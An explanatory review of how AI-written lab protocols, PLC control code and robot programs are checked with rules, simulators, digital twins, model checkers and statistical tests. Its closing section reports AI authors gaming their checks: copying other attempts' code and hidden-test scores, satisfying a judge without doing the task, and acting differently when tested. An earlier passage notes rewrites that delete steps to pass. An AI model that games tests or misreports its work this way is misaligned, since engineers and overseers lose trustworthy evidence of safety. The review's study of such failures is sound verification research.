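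*RABIT, a Robot Arm Bug Intervention Tool for Self-Driving Labs* (Wattoo, Vitis and colleagues, 2024) describes a checker with 11 general rules and four specific to one chemistry laboratory at the University of British Columbia. One general rule is that a robot arm may not enter a device with a closed door. Without any 3D simulation, this rule would have caught the mistake that five of the six models made in the PRISM test, but not the plates that faced the wrong way.

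RABIT tests each command before the equipment executes it, then compares the devices' reported state with the expected state. To evaluate it, a colleague made 16 harmful changes to working programs. RABIT caught eight. After the team modified it in response to the misses, it caught 12, and adding a simulator for one of the arms raised the total to 13. It never raised a false alarm. The later scores probably overstate how well it would catch new mistakes, because the team had already seen the test cases.

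One change removed the command to pick up a vial. The arm continued with an empty gripper, and RABIT did not detect the error because the gripper had no sensor to show whether it held anything. RABIT also missed a case in which the arm cleared the platform but the vial in its gripper did not. The team fixed this by including the held object in the arm's dimensions.

Other checkers examine the text of a protocol before the run. *Errors are Useful Prompts* (Skreta, Yoshikawa and colleagues, 2023) describes CLAIRify, a system that uses GPT-3 to translate chemistry instructions into a formal language called XDL. Its checker tests whether each action exists in XDL and has the required details, and whether the protocol lists all the equipment and chemicals it uses. Within ten attempts, the system produced plans that passed these checks for 105 of 108 research procedures and all 40 simple classroom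 experiments.

Chemists who read those plans still found errors. Some plans reused a container without washing it, and others set a heater's temperature to "boiling point" instead of a number. Checking the type of each value would catch the second error, but catching the first requires a record of what each container has held.

*AEGIS* (Setty, Ramanathan and colleagues, 2026) gives 22 rules that programs must follow for particular experiments to serve their purpose. In a PCR, for example, the pipette needs a fresh tip when it moves from a well with DNA to a control well that should have none. If it reuses the tip, every command still works, but the control may become contaminated and show a signal. A language model checks the program against the rules.

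The team tested five language models on 24 protocols. They had planted errors in 13 and taken the other 11 from the liquid handler maker's tutorials and library. Two of the 11 contained real errors in how they reused tips. All five models found the 13 planted errors and these two. A program that searched for the rules' patterns without a language model missed five of the 15, mostly because finding them required following the code through loops and functions.

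The rules mainly reduced false alarms. Each model wrongly rejected between one and three of the nine correct protocols when it had the rules, whereas GPT-4o rejected eight without them. Every planted error broke one of the 22 rules, so the test does not measure how often the system would find a mistake that no rule covers.

Rules can also apply to an agent that chooses one action at a time and has no complete protocol to simulate. *LabEvolver* (2026) describes a check that stops a robot from picking up a pH meter while still holding a test tube. *LabGuard* (2026) turns written laboratory rules into software that can block an action, such as one that would make a container overflow.

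### Simulating liquids and reactions

Rules cannot predict how much liquid a robot will pour or when a reaction will finish. *MATTERIX* (Darvish, Sohal and colleagues, 2026) adds moving liquids, powders, heat and simple chemical reactions to a robot simulator. In ten trials, a real arm poured an average of 59.6 milliliters from a beaker, close to the 61.3 milliliters in the simulation.

But the real amounts varied more, by ±7.9 milliliters compared with ±4.4 in simulation, a difference that a check based on the average would miss. Suppose the next step needs at least 50 milliliters. If these ranges are standard deviations and the amounts follow a normal distribution, the simulated robot pours too little about 0.5 percent of the time and the real one about 11 percent.

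The simulator also made one reaction run faster than it did in the real beaker. An error in that direction can cause a false pass, because the simulation approves a waiting time that is too short. In a first-order reaction, the fraction of the starting material that has reacted after time t is

1 − e^(−kt),

where k is the reaction rate. A wait of 3/k gives a result of 95 percent. If the real rate is half the simulated one, only 78 percent has reacted by then.

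Predictions can be much more accurate when the physics is simple and sensors have measured the actual equipment. Bai and colleagues modeled liquid moving through narrow tubes. Travel time depends mainly on tube volume and pump speed, so 650 microliters at 0.78 milliliters per minute take 50 seconds to pass a given point. After calibration, the agent's model predicted 12 new travel times of 5 to 10 minutes, each to within 1.4 seconds. The tests used one solvent and involved no chemical reactions.

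An agent can also record what it learns from measurements and use it in later protocols. In another Google experiment, the agent had to identify mixtures of dyes from camera images. It found that nearly empty wells introduced air bubbles and that very small transfers were inaccurate, so it recorded minimum volumes for both. A virtual run could enforce these minimums without having to simulate how bubbles form.

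It is less clear whether these notes improved the results. With the notes, an agent that could run several rounds of experiments reduced its error score from 307 to 58 on a new set of mixtures. But a similar agent had scored 85 on an earlier set without notes, and the error score of an agent limited to a single round rose slightly with them, from 142 to 162. The mixtures varied in difficulty, so a fair test would repeat the same set many times with and without the notes.

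## AI-written control code and set-points for industrial plant

A PLC repeats its program continuously, often many times a second, for as long as the plant is running, whereas a milling program or a laboratory protocol ends after its last command.

In each pass, called a scan, the PLC reads its sensors, runs the program and updates its outputs (Chen, Hu and colleagues, *Compilation Is Not Correctness*, 2026). The PLC also keeps some values in memory between scans, so the same sensor readings can produce different outputs depending on what happened earlier.

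A PLC program responds to sensor readings instead of setting out one sequence of motions, as G-code does. Those readings depend on what the plant did after the previous scan, so a simulation must include a model of the plant as well as the controller.

Stopping is also less useful for a chemical reactor than for a mill, because the reactor may keep producing heat afterwards. Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Action*, simulated a reactor whose cooling jacket gradually became worse at removing heat. The controller opened the coolant valve to its limit, but the temperature still rose past the safety threshold and fell only after the flow of chemicals into the reactor was cut. Freezing every valve in place, which is roughly what pausing a mill does, would have left the reactor heating up.

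### Errors that last two scans

Some errors in a PLC program are easy to miss because the program goes wrong only briefly and then recovers. Chen and colleagues give the example of a shift register, a row of stored bits that all move one place when a signal arrives. A factory might use one to track which positions on a conveyor hold a part.

The correct program copies the third bit into the fourth, then the second into the third, then the first into the second, and finally puts the new value in the first. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the same assignments in the opposite order, so its program replaced the first bit with the new value before copying the old one, then copied that value into the other three. With 1111 stored and a new value of 0, the correct result is 0111, but GPT-4o's program gave 0000.

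Two scans later, a reset cleared the register in both programs and their outputs agreed again. The faulty program had compiled, run to the end and finished with the right outputs.

Chen and colleagues examined 157 cases in which an AI-written program ran but gave a wrong output at some point. Comparing only the final outputs would have missed 98 of them, and comparing outputs only at every fifth scan would have missed 34. A collision check that tests a moving tool only at intervals can likewise miss a collision that happens between tests.

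### Virtual commissioning

Engineers often test a PLC program against a simulated plant before start-up, which they call virtual commissioning. The program runs on the real controller or on an emulator, much as G-code runs on a virtual controller. After each scan, the simulation calculates how the equipment responds and sends back new sensor readings:

outputs = program(memory, sensor readings)
new plant state = plant model(old plant state, outputs)
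new sensor readings = sensor model(new plant state)

The engineers can then try a normal start-up, a slow valve or a failed sensor without risking the equipment. Siemens and Mitsubishi Electric sell software for this.

*PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows why a test has to include the plant. A program tells a gripper to close, waits for a fixed time and then raises the lift. Suppose the wait is 0.5 seconds and the gripper takes 0.3 to 0.7 seconds to close. The commands are always in the right order, so the program passes a test that checks only its outputs. But if the gripper takes longer than the wait, the lift rises without the part. A simulation will reveal this if it includes the slower closing times. The program should wait for a sensor to confirm the grip.

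### How often AI-written PLC code works

Most research in this area uses Structured Text, a standard programming language for PLCs. Early systems focused on getting the code to compile and checking it against written requirements. According to *Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design* (2026), adding a syntax checker, a compiler and a model checker raised the success rate of AI-written PLC code from 47 to 72 percent in one project. *AutoPLC* (2024) reports that all its programs for one widely used test set compiled.

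Compiling is a weak test of whether control code is correct. Chen and colleagues had eight language models write programs for 301 tasks, each in four ways. Of the 9,632 programs, 84 percent compiled, but only 72 percent gave the correct outputs at every scan. The most common faults were in how programs updated their outputs, in arithmetic and limits, and in timing or the order of calls.

The tasks were small, and the correct versions had a median length of 29 lines. When the models wrote code directly from the description, they succeeded on 87 percent of tasks that needed up to 20 lines but only 49 percent of those that needed more than 80.

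The team then tried a more elaborate method. The model first writes a set of tests, then writes five versions of the program without access to them. It gets one chance to repair each version that doesn't compile, and the software picks the version that does best on the tests. This raised the average success rate from 75 to 83 percent. However, the same model writes the tests and the code, so a misreading of the task may lead to the same mistake in both.

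Kim and colleagues went further and connected the programs to a simulated plant. Their 100 tasks include positioning a table, moving parts between machines and coordinating jobs that share equipment. Each program had to work under several conditions, such as different starting positions or response times, which made 473 cases in all. The models had one attempt per program and no feedback, and the team repeated the experiment three times. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the plant completed its task:

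| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84 | 84 | 25 | 63 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 97 | 83 | 14 | 61 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80 | 69 | 19 | 53 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 81 | 72 | 3 | 49 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 75 | 51 | 1 | 38 |
| GPT-4o | 9 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

An easy task involves one basic function, a medium task involves several functions of one job, and a hard task involves several jobs that compete for the same equipment. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and GPT-5.5 from April 2026, so the table also shows how quickly the models have improved. The table doesn't include GPT-6 Astra, which did well at writing machining programs in the MillBill study.

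Doubling the time allowed for completion raised GPT-5.5's overall success rate by only about one percentage point, so slow programs alone do not explain the failures on hard tasks.

A program can complete the task and still be unsafe. Gemini 3.1 Pro's programs completed the task in 758 runs but broke a safety rule in 71 of them, for example by moving something before another device was clear. A check of only the plant's final state would have accepted all 71, just as inspecting only a finished part can miss a collision during milling.

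Kim and colleagues have not compared their simulated plant with real equipment, and the simulation leaves out contact forces and bending. Some programs that passed in it might therefore fail in a factory.

### Do repair loops help?

Kim and colleagues also tested four published systems that check and rewrite their own code, using GPT-5.5 in each. The best completed 63 percent of cases and the worst 53 percent. A matching set of programs that GPT-5.5 wrote in one attempt completed 61 percent. None of the differences was large enough to rule out chance.

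None of the four systems received results from the simulated plant. They relied on compilers, model checkers and their own tests, so the experiment doesn't show whether feedback from a plant simulation would help. In machining, feedback from a simulator improved MillBill's programs.

One of the four, SemaPLC, looks better in its developers' own tests. *SemaPLC* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reads the existing project, writes code to fit it, compiles the result and runs it with simulated sensor inputs. Any edit invalidates all earlier test results.

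In one task, the set-point (the target value for a controller) in part of a refinery had to be 500 when flow was low and 2,500 when a sensor failed. The first program SemaPLC wrote compiled, but it produced 2,500 in a low-flow test. The agent found that the program used one value for both conditions, corrected it and ran the tests again.

Tu and colleagues measured how much each check contributed on 65 tasks of this kind, using the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The score is the average percentage of outputs that matched those of a correct program:

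| Checks | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 23 |
| Review against the requirements | 30 |
| Review and compiler | 44 |
| Review, compiler and test runs | 54 |

The test runs added 10 points even though they barely changed the number of programs that compiled. They also nearly doubled the text the model had to process.

The results depend heavily on the test. Chen and colleagues rebuilt SemaPLC with GPT-4o and found that it solved 46 percent of their tasks, compared with 73 percent when GPT-4o wrote the code directly. Both outside teams had to adapt the system and limit its budget, which may explain part of the difference. Even so, a company would need to measure whether a checking loop improves its own code.

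The robot maker KUKA already uses SemaPLC. Development time fell by an average of 45 percent, according to reports from its internal projects, but this figure does not measure how many errors remained.

### Searching every reachable state

A simulation tests only the situations someone chooses to run. A model checker takes a formal model of the program and searches every state the model can reach for any that violate a stated property, such as "the tank's inlet and drain valves are never open together". If the search finishes without finding a violation, the property holds for every sequence of inputs in the model, including those nobody thought to simulate.

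Model checking is difficult because a control program can have so many states. Thirty on/off signals have 2³⁰ possible combinations, more than a billion, and timers and counters add more. In Kim and colleagues' tests, the model checker in a system called Agents4PLC ran out of time on 69 of 100 tasks.

Tu and colleagues' model checker could neither prove nor disprove any of the 174 properties for programs that contained a common type of timer. This is a serious limitation because most real plants need timers, though other model checkers may handle them better.

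When the search does finish, the result can be valuable. The 11 Agents4PLC programs that passed all their checks completed the task in 37 of 40 cases in the simulated plant and broke no safety rules. These programs may have been for simpler tasks, so their success can't be attributed entirely to the check.

The three failures apparently all came from one program, which had to make a gripper release a part onto a receiver. A sensor turned on once the receiver had the part, but the program used this signal to mean that the receiver was ready for the part. It therefore waited for the signal before opening the gripper, and the signal never came because the part could not reach the receiver until the gripper opened.

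The properties that the system wrote for the model checker contained the same mistaken assumption as the program, so the program satisfied them. The model checker also had no model of the plant. It allowed the sensor to turn on at any time, so its search could not show that the signal would never come. The problem appeared immediately in the simulated plant, where the part stayed in the gripper.

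Checking the code without a model of the plant can also cause false alarms. If a cylinder has one sensor at each end, a model checker with unrestricted inputs will check the case where both are on. It may then report a violation that could happen only if a sensor failed.

People also make mistakes when writing properties. When PLC engineers audited the 117 tasks that Tu and colleagues used for part of their evaluation, they found defects in the checks for 43 of them. Even after the repairs, a program could pass by satisfying 80 percent of its properties, so a program with five properties could violate one and still pass. SemaPLC passed 73 percent of these tasks on average. The 80 percent threshold is reasonable for comparing systems, but not for approving a program that controls a real valve.

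### Agents that adjust a running plant

An AI agent can also change a PLC program's set-points, or specify how it responds to a fault, without rewriting the program. In their survey *Large Language Models in the Loop*, Du and Chan (2026) recommend that a conventional controller react within milliseconds and keep the process stable, while the language model adjusts the controller's targets every few seconds or minutes.

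The argument for stability assumes that the model's errors are usually small. A language model doesn't guarantee this, but other software can reject any set-point outside a fixed range. If a reactor is safe at any set-point between 60 and 80°C, that software can block a mistaken set-point of 800°C, but it would let through a mistaken 78°C, which may waste energy or spoil a batch.

*Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2025) tested a more direct approach on a small laboratory rig with two heaters. A language model chose the power for each heater, a digital twin predicted the result, and a set of rules accepted the choice or sent it back for another attempt. The system held the average temperature about as well as a conventional controller, even with a persistent disturbance that affected the heaters unequally. This is one of the few tests on physical equipment, but the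 rig is far simpler than a plant and can do little damage.

In later experiments, Vyas, Gill and colleagues tested responses to faults in two simulated plants: a module that mixes liquids from three tanks in a fourth, and the reactor described earlier. One agent chose a state for the plant to move to, and another chose the valve positions, pump commands or set-points. The twin then simulated the response with the fault present, and fixed rules checked the result against the plant's limits.

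The team ran each fault ten times with two small OpenAI models, both from 2024 or early 2025. The numbers are successful runs:

| Plant and fault | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing: failed pump | 10 | 10 |
| Mixing: weakened pump | 10 | 5 |
| Mixing: clogged pipe | 10 | 10 |
| Mixing: leak | 10 | 10 |
| Mixing: faulty sensor | 10 | 6 |
| Reactor: reduced heat transfer | 8 | 9 |
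| Reactor: weakened outlet pump | 10 | 10 |
| Reactor: coolant valve nearly stuck closed | 10 | 4 |

With the weakened pump, GPT-4o-mini chose the right recovery state and switched on everything needed, but often switched on the weakened pump as well. With the faulty sensor, it tended to send liquid through a bypass when the normal route still worked.

Feedback from the twin helped GPT-4.1-mini find a safe response to the stuck coolant valve, typically after about two corrections. It didn't help GPT-4o-mini, which failed in every run where its first proposal needed correcting. In PerceptTwin's tests of robot plans, the weakest model also gained least from feedback.

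After five rejected proposals for the reactor, a fixed fallback policy took over. The team counted the run as a failure even if the reactor stayed under control.

An earlier version had a less cautious fallback. Gill, Vyas and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging LLM Agents and Digital Twins for Fault Handling in Process Plants*, tested GPT-4o on a clogged pipe in the mixing module. It took between 12 and 15 of the 15 correct actions, depending on how the prompt described the plant. But according to the published algorithm, once the model has used up its retries, the software sends its latest proposal to the plant anyway. The twin's rejection then only delays a bad command. (The plant was a simulation, so this did no harm, and the paper's general design calls for a safety system to take over instead.)

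These experiments show little about what happens when the twin is wrong, because the plant it represented was also a simulation. Real equipment might transfer heat less well than the twin predicts, or have two faults at once. Vyas, Gill and colleagues also point out that a twin can test a response only to faults that someone has already modeled. The twin's checks are least reliable for unfamiliar faults, which are the ones an operator would most want help with.

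### A tank that keeps filling

A mill waits while the simulation runs, but a plant keeps changing. Suppose a tank is filling at 2 liters per second and the latest reading shows room for another 60 liters. An agent proposes closing the inlet valve. The reading is already 5 seconds old, and the twin takes 20 seconds to check the command. When the command arrives, the remaining room is

60 − 2 × (5 + 20) = 10 liters.

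The tank will be full 5 seconds later. If the valve takes 8 seconds to close and the flow falls steadily during that time, another 8 liters will enter, leaving room for 2. If the flow was actually 2.5 liters per second, the tank has already overflowed.

The twin can easily miss this. If it starts from the old reading and closes the valve at once, the simulated tank has more than 50 liters to spare, and the command passes. The twin should first calculate what state the plant will be in when the command arrives, then test the command from that state. It also needs to allow for uncertainty in the flow and for checks that take longer than usual.

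If the agent's command arrives 10 seconds late, the tank's level may have changed so much that the digital twin's prediction no longer applies. The controller can reject any command that arrives after a deadline, or when the measured level differs too much from the predicted one. But rejecting a command to close a valve leaves it open, so something else must then stop the flow.

The same problem arises when the language model fails to answer. Du and Chan assume that the controller keeps using the last set-point until a new one arrives. This works for a reactor holding a steady temperature, but it makes the tank overflow.

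The delays in the tank example are realistic. In Vyas, Gill and colleagues' experiments, each call to the language model took 2 to 3 seconds, but a complete run averaged 33 to 52 seconds, depending on the plant and the model. In 33 seconds, 66 liters would flow into the tank, more than it could hold. The team considers such delays acceptable for slow processes but not for those that need a response within milliseconds.

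A faster model or a simpler twin would help, but a PLC rule that closes the valve at a set level needs neither and acts within one or two scan cycles. An agent is more useful for decisions that can wait, such as whether to reduce production for the rest of the day.

### Human approval

A person can catch some mistakes that a digital twin can't. *From Human Intent to Strategy Decisions* (Ko and Lin, 2026) describes a system in which an operator asks for a change in plain language, a language model turns the request into several possible plans, and a digital twin tests them. The operator sees the best plan with the evidence for it and decides whether to use it.

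Ko and Lin tested this on four simulated lines where robots sort surgical instruments. The system behaved as expected in 18 of 28 cases. It intercepted seven of eight invalid requests and rejected two sets of plans because they were too slow. In one case, the language model mistranslated a rule about which instruments should have priority, and the faulty plan went on to simulation. The twin can show that a plan works, but not that it matches the operator's request. Showing the operator the original request next to the translated rule would make such mistakes easier to spot.

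Official guidance also calls for human oversight. In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the Australian Signals Directorate and agencies from several other countries issued non-binding joint principles for using AI in operational technology, the computer systems that control physical equipment. The agencies advise operators to test AI models continuously, keep people responsible for safety and plan for the AI to fail. They warn against letting language models make safety decisions. In the dissertation *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems*, which is based on several prototypes, Xia (2026) likewise concludes that safety-critical situations still need human intervention.

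Approving PLC code fits easily into existing practice. An engineer can read the program, watch it run against the simulated plant and take a day to decide, because the old program keeps running in the meantime. Set-points are harder to approve because they can leave much less time. In the tank example, an operator would have less than 5 seconds to read the proposal, study the simulation and decide. For decisions that fast, people have to approve limits in advance, such as the range of each set-point and how quickly it may change, and leave the individual commands to software.

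## What a passed simulation establishes

A program that finishes a simulation without an error is safe to run only if five other statements are true:

- The code that ran in the simulator is the code that will run on the machine.
- The simulation started from the machine's actual state.
- The model includes every physical effect that could cause harm.
- The error tests cover every kind of harm that matters.
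- The simulation tried every branch that the program could take.

A careful machine shop can nearly satisfy all five for a G-code file, but they are harder to satisfy for an AI agent that reads sensors and chooses each command as it goes.

### The premises for a file and for an agent

A shop can confirm that it is running the tested file by comparing hashes, but the file alone doesn't determine the motion. In *Compile Once, Run Cheap*, Bai, Bai and colleagues (2026) had AI coding agents write programs for a simulated two-armed robot, then froze and tested the finished programs. Before each later run, their software checks the file hashes. It also checks the simulator version and a record of the graphics card, driver and motion planner, because small differences in the planner's arithmetic can change the result even when the table is set up identically. An agent that chooses its commands during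 the run has no finished file to check. Engineers can keep the language model and its instructions unchanged, but Du and Chan point out that the same prompt can still produce different outputs.

The starting state of a milling job depends mainly on a few measurements that the operator makes once. An agent takes new readings throughout the job, and any of them may be wrong. The safety proof in *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (2026) assumes correct sensing, but the paper reports that 40 of 5,537 sensed values on a simulated rover, or 0.72 percent, were wrong. If errors are independent, a job with 100 readings has a 51 percent chance of including at least one wrong value. Most wrong values do no harm, and none of the system's runs on the rover included a hazardous action. The state can also change during the check, as it does in a tank that keeps filling.

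An engineer can read the commands in a G-code file and decide which physical effects the model needs. If a thin tool makes a deep cut, for instance, the model has to calculate how the tool bends. When an agent writes the commands, the engineer has to guess what it might do. If it pours a liquid in a simulator that models only solid bodies, the simulation can't show a spill.

Error tests can easily be too narrow. The safety monitor that Bai and colleagues use ends a run if the robot drops a task object off the table or moves outside the work area. The table can also hold up to ten unrelated objects, which the monitor doesn't check and the motion planner doesn't steer around. A program could knock over a glass on its way to a cup and still pass. *HospitalBench* (2026), a set of simulated hospital tasks for robots, warns against treating a high score as evidence of safety near patients or staff,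 because its harm events are only stand-ins for real harm.

### One path or a million

A G-code file with no sensor readings or conditional jumps has only one execution path, so one replay covers the whole program if the other premises hold.

In a reactive program, where each command depends on the result of the last, twenty decisions with two options each give 2²⁰ (1,048,576) paths, and a replay covers one of them. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) gives this growth as one reason why such systems are hard to test. A G-code program that uses a probe can branch too, but someone can usually list its branches and simulate each one, which isn't possible for an agent that can write any command.

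Engineers can instead run random trials, search for the worst case, or try to prove that no failure is possible. Suppose a robot arm carries a box past a post with a planned gap of 9 mm. The box may sit up to 5 mm off center in the gripper, and the camera may misplace the post by up to 5 mm. If every error in those ranges is equally likely and the two are independent, the box hits the post only when they add up to more than 9 mm in the wrong direction. The probability is

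(1 × 1/2)/(10 × 10) = 0.005,

or one run in 200. A hundred random trials would miss the collision entirely 61 percent of the time.

A search can find it much sooner. The simulator reports the remaining gap after each trial, and the search adjusts the errors to shrink that gap. The search soon reaches 5 mm for both errors, where the box overlaps the post by 1 mm.

That result shows that a collision is possible but not how often to expect one. To estimate the frequency, the engineer can concentrate the trials on the conditions where failures occur, then weight the results by how often those conditions arise. In this example, a collision requires both errors to exceed 4 mm, which happens in 1 percent of runs. If half the trials under those conditions end in a collision, the overall rate is 0.5 × 1 percent = 0.5 percent.

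Search also tends to settle on a single failure and leave others unexplored, according to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024). Fixing that failure may leave a different one in place. *Part-X*, another failure-search method, estimates the probability that undiscovered failures exist, which helps an engineer decide when to stop searching.

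A proof covers the whole range of errors at once. If the planned gap were 11 mm, two errors of up to 5 mm each could not close it, so the engineer would need no trials. But the proof would not apply if the camera were off by 7 mm.

Proofs get much harder when each error affects the next decision. Corso and colleagues note that large neural networks are generally too big to analyze this way. Du and Chan find that most control systems that include a language model also lack formal stability proofs.

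Whichever method engineers choose, they need to include faults. *Alpha* (2026) introduced faults into simulated robot tasks. When the fault involved positions the arm could not reach, a scripted controller left the permitted workspace only at the highest fault intensity, while a language model also did so at low and medium intensity. There were only one or two incidents at each level, so the comparison is weak evidence about language models in general, but tests without faults would have shown no difference between the two controllers.

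### What 100 clean runs show

Suppose a program causes a collision with probability p on each run, independently of the other runs. The chance of n runs without a collision is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives the usual upper limit on p after a clean test:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

| Runs without a collision | 95% upper limit on the collision rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
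| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

The limit means that a program with a higher collision rate would pass such a test less than 5 percent of the time. It does not mean that the program has a 95 percent chance of being safe. (Some papers give 3.6 percent for 100 runs because they use a two-sided interval, which puts only 2.5 percent on each side.)

CoEx's 100 trajectories without a collision between arms are compatible with a collision rate as high as 3 percent, which is high for a machine. At that rate, a robot that repeated the task 100 times a day would have about three collisions a day. To lower the upper limit on the rate to one in 1,000, an engineer would need about 3,000 clean runs.

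The formula also assumes that the runs are independent. *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests learned control policies, meets this condition by drawing a new starting state and new random disturbances for every run. Suppose an engineer tests ten table layouts ten times each, and repeated runs on the same layout always give the same result. The test then contains only ten independent runs, and the limit is 26 percent instead of 3 percent. Longer runs don't lower the limit either, because an episode with 1,000 steps still counts as one trial, as the survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes.

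Even a perfectly independent test applies only to similar conditions. A thousand clean runs with dry boxes say little about wet ones.

The experiments by Bai and colleagues show how much luck a 100-run test involves. To pass, a program had to succeed on at least 95 new layouts with no safety aborts. An abort usually meant that an object had been knocked out of the work area or dropped off the table. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 5.5, tried 20 times to write such programs for seven tasks. Twelve of the programs reached 95 successes, but only seven passed, because the other five had one to four aborts.

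A program with a true abort rate of 1 percent has a 37 percent chance of passing this safety test, which requires 100 runs without an abort (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). A program that rarely aborts can also fail. One program failed because of a single abort but had none in 300 further runs. Another had two aborts in the test and 11 in the next 300 runs, while a third had four and then eight, so the test ranked them in the wrong order. One of the seven approved programs later aborted on a new layout.

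Bai and colleagues allow no retakes, because repeating the test until a program passes would defeat the test's purpose. A program with an abort rate of 3 percent has about a 5 percent chance of passing a single test, but a 39 percent chance of passing at least one of ten independent tests.

### Combining simulated and real trials

All these limits describe the simulated robot. Extending them to the real one requires some evidence of how often the two differ.

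Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, run some tests both in simulation and on a real robot, and many more in simulation alone. They then calculate

estimated real score = average simulated score + average of (real − simulated) in the paired tests.

Suppose a robot succeeds in 90 percent of all simulated tests. In the paired tests, it succeeds 88 percent of the time in simulation and 78 percent in reality. The correction is −10 points, so the estimated real success rate is 80 percent. The method also calculates a confidence interval, which is valid even if the simulator is badly wrong, as long as the engineer chooses the paired tests at random.

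A bad simulator does make the interval wider. If real and simulated scores vary by the same amount σ² and have a correlation of ρ, the difference between them has a variance of

2σ²(1 − ρ).

The variance of the paired differences is smaller than σ², the variance of the real scores alone, only if ρ is greater than 0.5. Below that, the simulator makes the estimate worse.

The team tested two learned policies on picking up toy kitchen items and putting them on a plate or in a box. With correlations of 0.72 and 0.59 between simulated and real results, adding simulations saved 20 to 25 percent of the real trials needed for an equally narrow interval. In a third case the correlation was −0.05, and simulation saved no real trials. Even when the correlation is high, adding more simulations eventually stops helping, because the number of real trials limits how precisely anyone can measure the correction.

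*Beyond Binary Success* (2026) uses the same approach in another robot benchmark. The approach works well for average performance but much less well for rare crashes. If 60 paired tests include no real collision, the collision rate could still be almost 5 percent. A million more simulations can't lower that upper limit if the simulator doesn't model the cause of the collisions.

Another approach bounds the simulator's error directly. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) calculates a limit on the difference between the model's prediction and the system's average response, for every state and command, with a stated level of confidence. An engineer can use that limit as a safety margin, like the clearance around a milling tool. Because the limit covers only the average response, the margin must also allow for variation between runs.

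Both approaches require real trials, which may be dangerous with an untested policy. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) avoids running the new policy by reusing data from an older one that is already operating safely. It gives more weight to actions that the new policy would choose more often.

Suppose the old policy goes left around an obstacle 80 percent of the time and right 20 percent, and the new one would go left 60 percent and right 40. Each recorded trip to the right then counts 40/20 = 2 times, and each trip to the left counts 60/80 = 0.75 times. If trips to the right end in a collision 1 percent of the time and trips to the left 0.1 percent, the estimate for the new policy is

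0.8 × 0.75 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 2 × 1% = 0.46%,

compared with 0.28 percent for the old one. The new policy may run only if the upper confidence limit on its expected harm is below a fixed maximum. A poor simulator produces worse candidates, so approval takes more real data, but it doesn't weaken the guarantee.

The method also limits the total risk from repeated updates. In its simplest form, the first test uses half of the allowed error probability, the next a sixth, then a twelfth, and so on. These fractions never add up to more than 1, however many updates follow.

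Tangri and Calliess tested the method on three benchmarks with deliberately optimistic simulators, and it stayed within its safety guarantee on all of them, though the "real" environments were also simulations. The method assumes that conditions stay the same and that the old policy sometimes takes every action the new one might take. If the old policy never moves right, for example, its records can't show what happens when the new one does. The second assumption rules out most new G-code programs, whose motions no earlier program has made.

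### What filtering and rewriting do to hidden defects

Suppose an AI system writes 1,000 programs. Ten percent have a defect that the simulation can detect, such as a collision with a modeled clamp. Independently, 2 percent have a defect that it can't detect, such as a wrong liquid volume in a simulator that doesn't track liquids.

The check rejects 100 programs and passes 900. Of those 900, 18 have a hidden defect, which is still 2 percent. The check has caught every visible defect, but a program that passes is just as likely to have a hidden defect as one that was never checked.

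Most systems have the model rewrite the rejected programs until they pass. If 10 percent of the 100 rewritten programs have hidden defects, the total is

(18 + 10)/1,000 = 2.8%.

The share has risen even though every program now passes. In general, if the check rejects a fraction r of programs, and hidden defects occur at a rate u in the programs that pass at once and v in the rewritten ones, the final rate is

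(1 − r)u + rv.

With a weaker model that fails half the time, the same values of u and v give 6 percent.

The 10 percent is an assumption, but there are reasons to expect v to be higher than u. Programs that fail at first may be for harder tasks. The model may also remove the reported error by deleting a step or changing something the check ignores. One protocol in the PRISM experiments passed after two rewrites but lacked the command to peel the seal off a plate.

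In eight controlled comparisons, Bai and colleagues found that repairing a program gave better results on unseen layouts than writing a new one from scratch, by an average of 15 percentage points per round. The repairs therefore weren't just tailored to familiar layouts. But the unseen layouts ran in the same simulator with the same error tests, so the comparisons can't reveal defects that the simulator doesn't model.

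Feedback also failed to eliminate rare errors that the simulator could detect. On a task of stacking three bowls, the AI author saw the aborts from 128 practice layouts after every round. In one attempt it reduced them from 36 to 4, but no repaired version had fewer than 4, and all three final programs failed the test.

A company can measure v by having people inspect a sample of rewritten programs separately from those that passed the first time. This would be easy if the company recorded how many times each program was rewritten.

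### Authors that learn the test

A person or model that writes programs and gets repeated feedback from a checker can learn, without any bad intent, to satisfy the checker instead of doing the job. Suppose a simulator treats every rapid move as a straight line, and a model is used to find the fastest milling program that passes. Raising the tool before each sideways move takes time, so the model will tend to produce programs that move the tool close to the clamps at full speed. Those programs are the most likely to cause a collision on a machine that makes rapid moves along a bent path.

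*Physical AI* gives the example of a robot that learns to make a cup look clean to an AI judge without cleaning it. The survey recommends that a judge used in training not also evaluate the final result. For machine programs, the separate check could be a run in a second simulator from a different company, a measurement on the real machine, or a person's inspection of a sample.

An author may also find the test material. Bai and colleagues examined the records of 58 attempts from an early version of their system and found that in five, the AI author had read and copied code, notes or scores from other attempts on the same computer. One of the copied programs had already been tested on the hidden layouts. The team excluded these attempts, gave each author a separate account, and began drawing the final test layouts only after freezing the program. These changes keep the answers secret, but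 an author can still exploit an error in the simulator, because the final test contains the same error.

A model may also act differently when it recognizes a test. Singh (2026) shows in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* that a passed test cannot establish limits on behavior that changes once testing ends.

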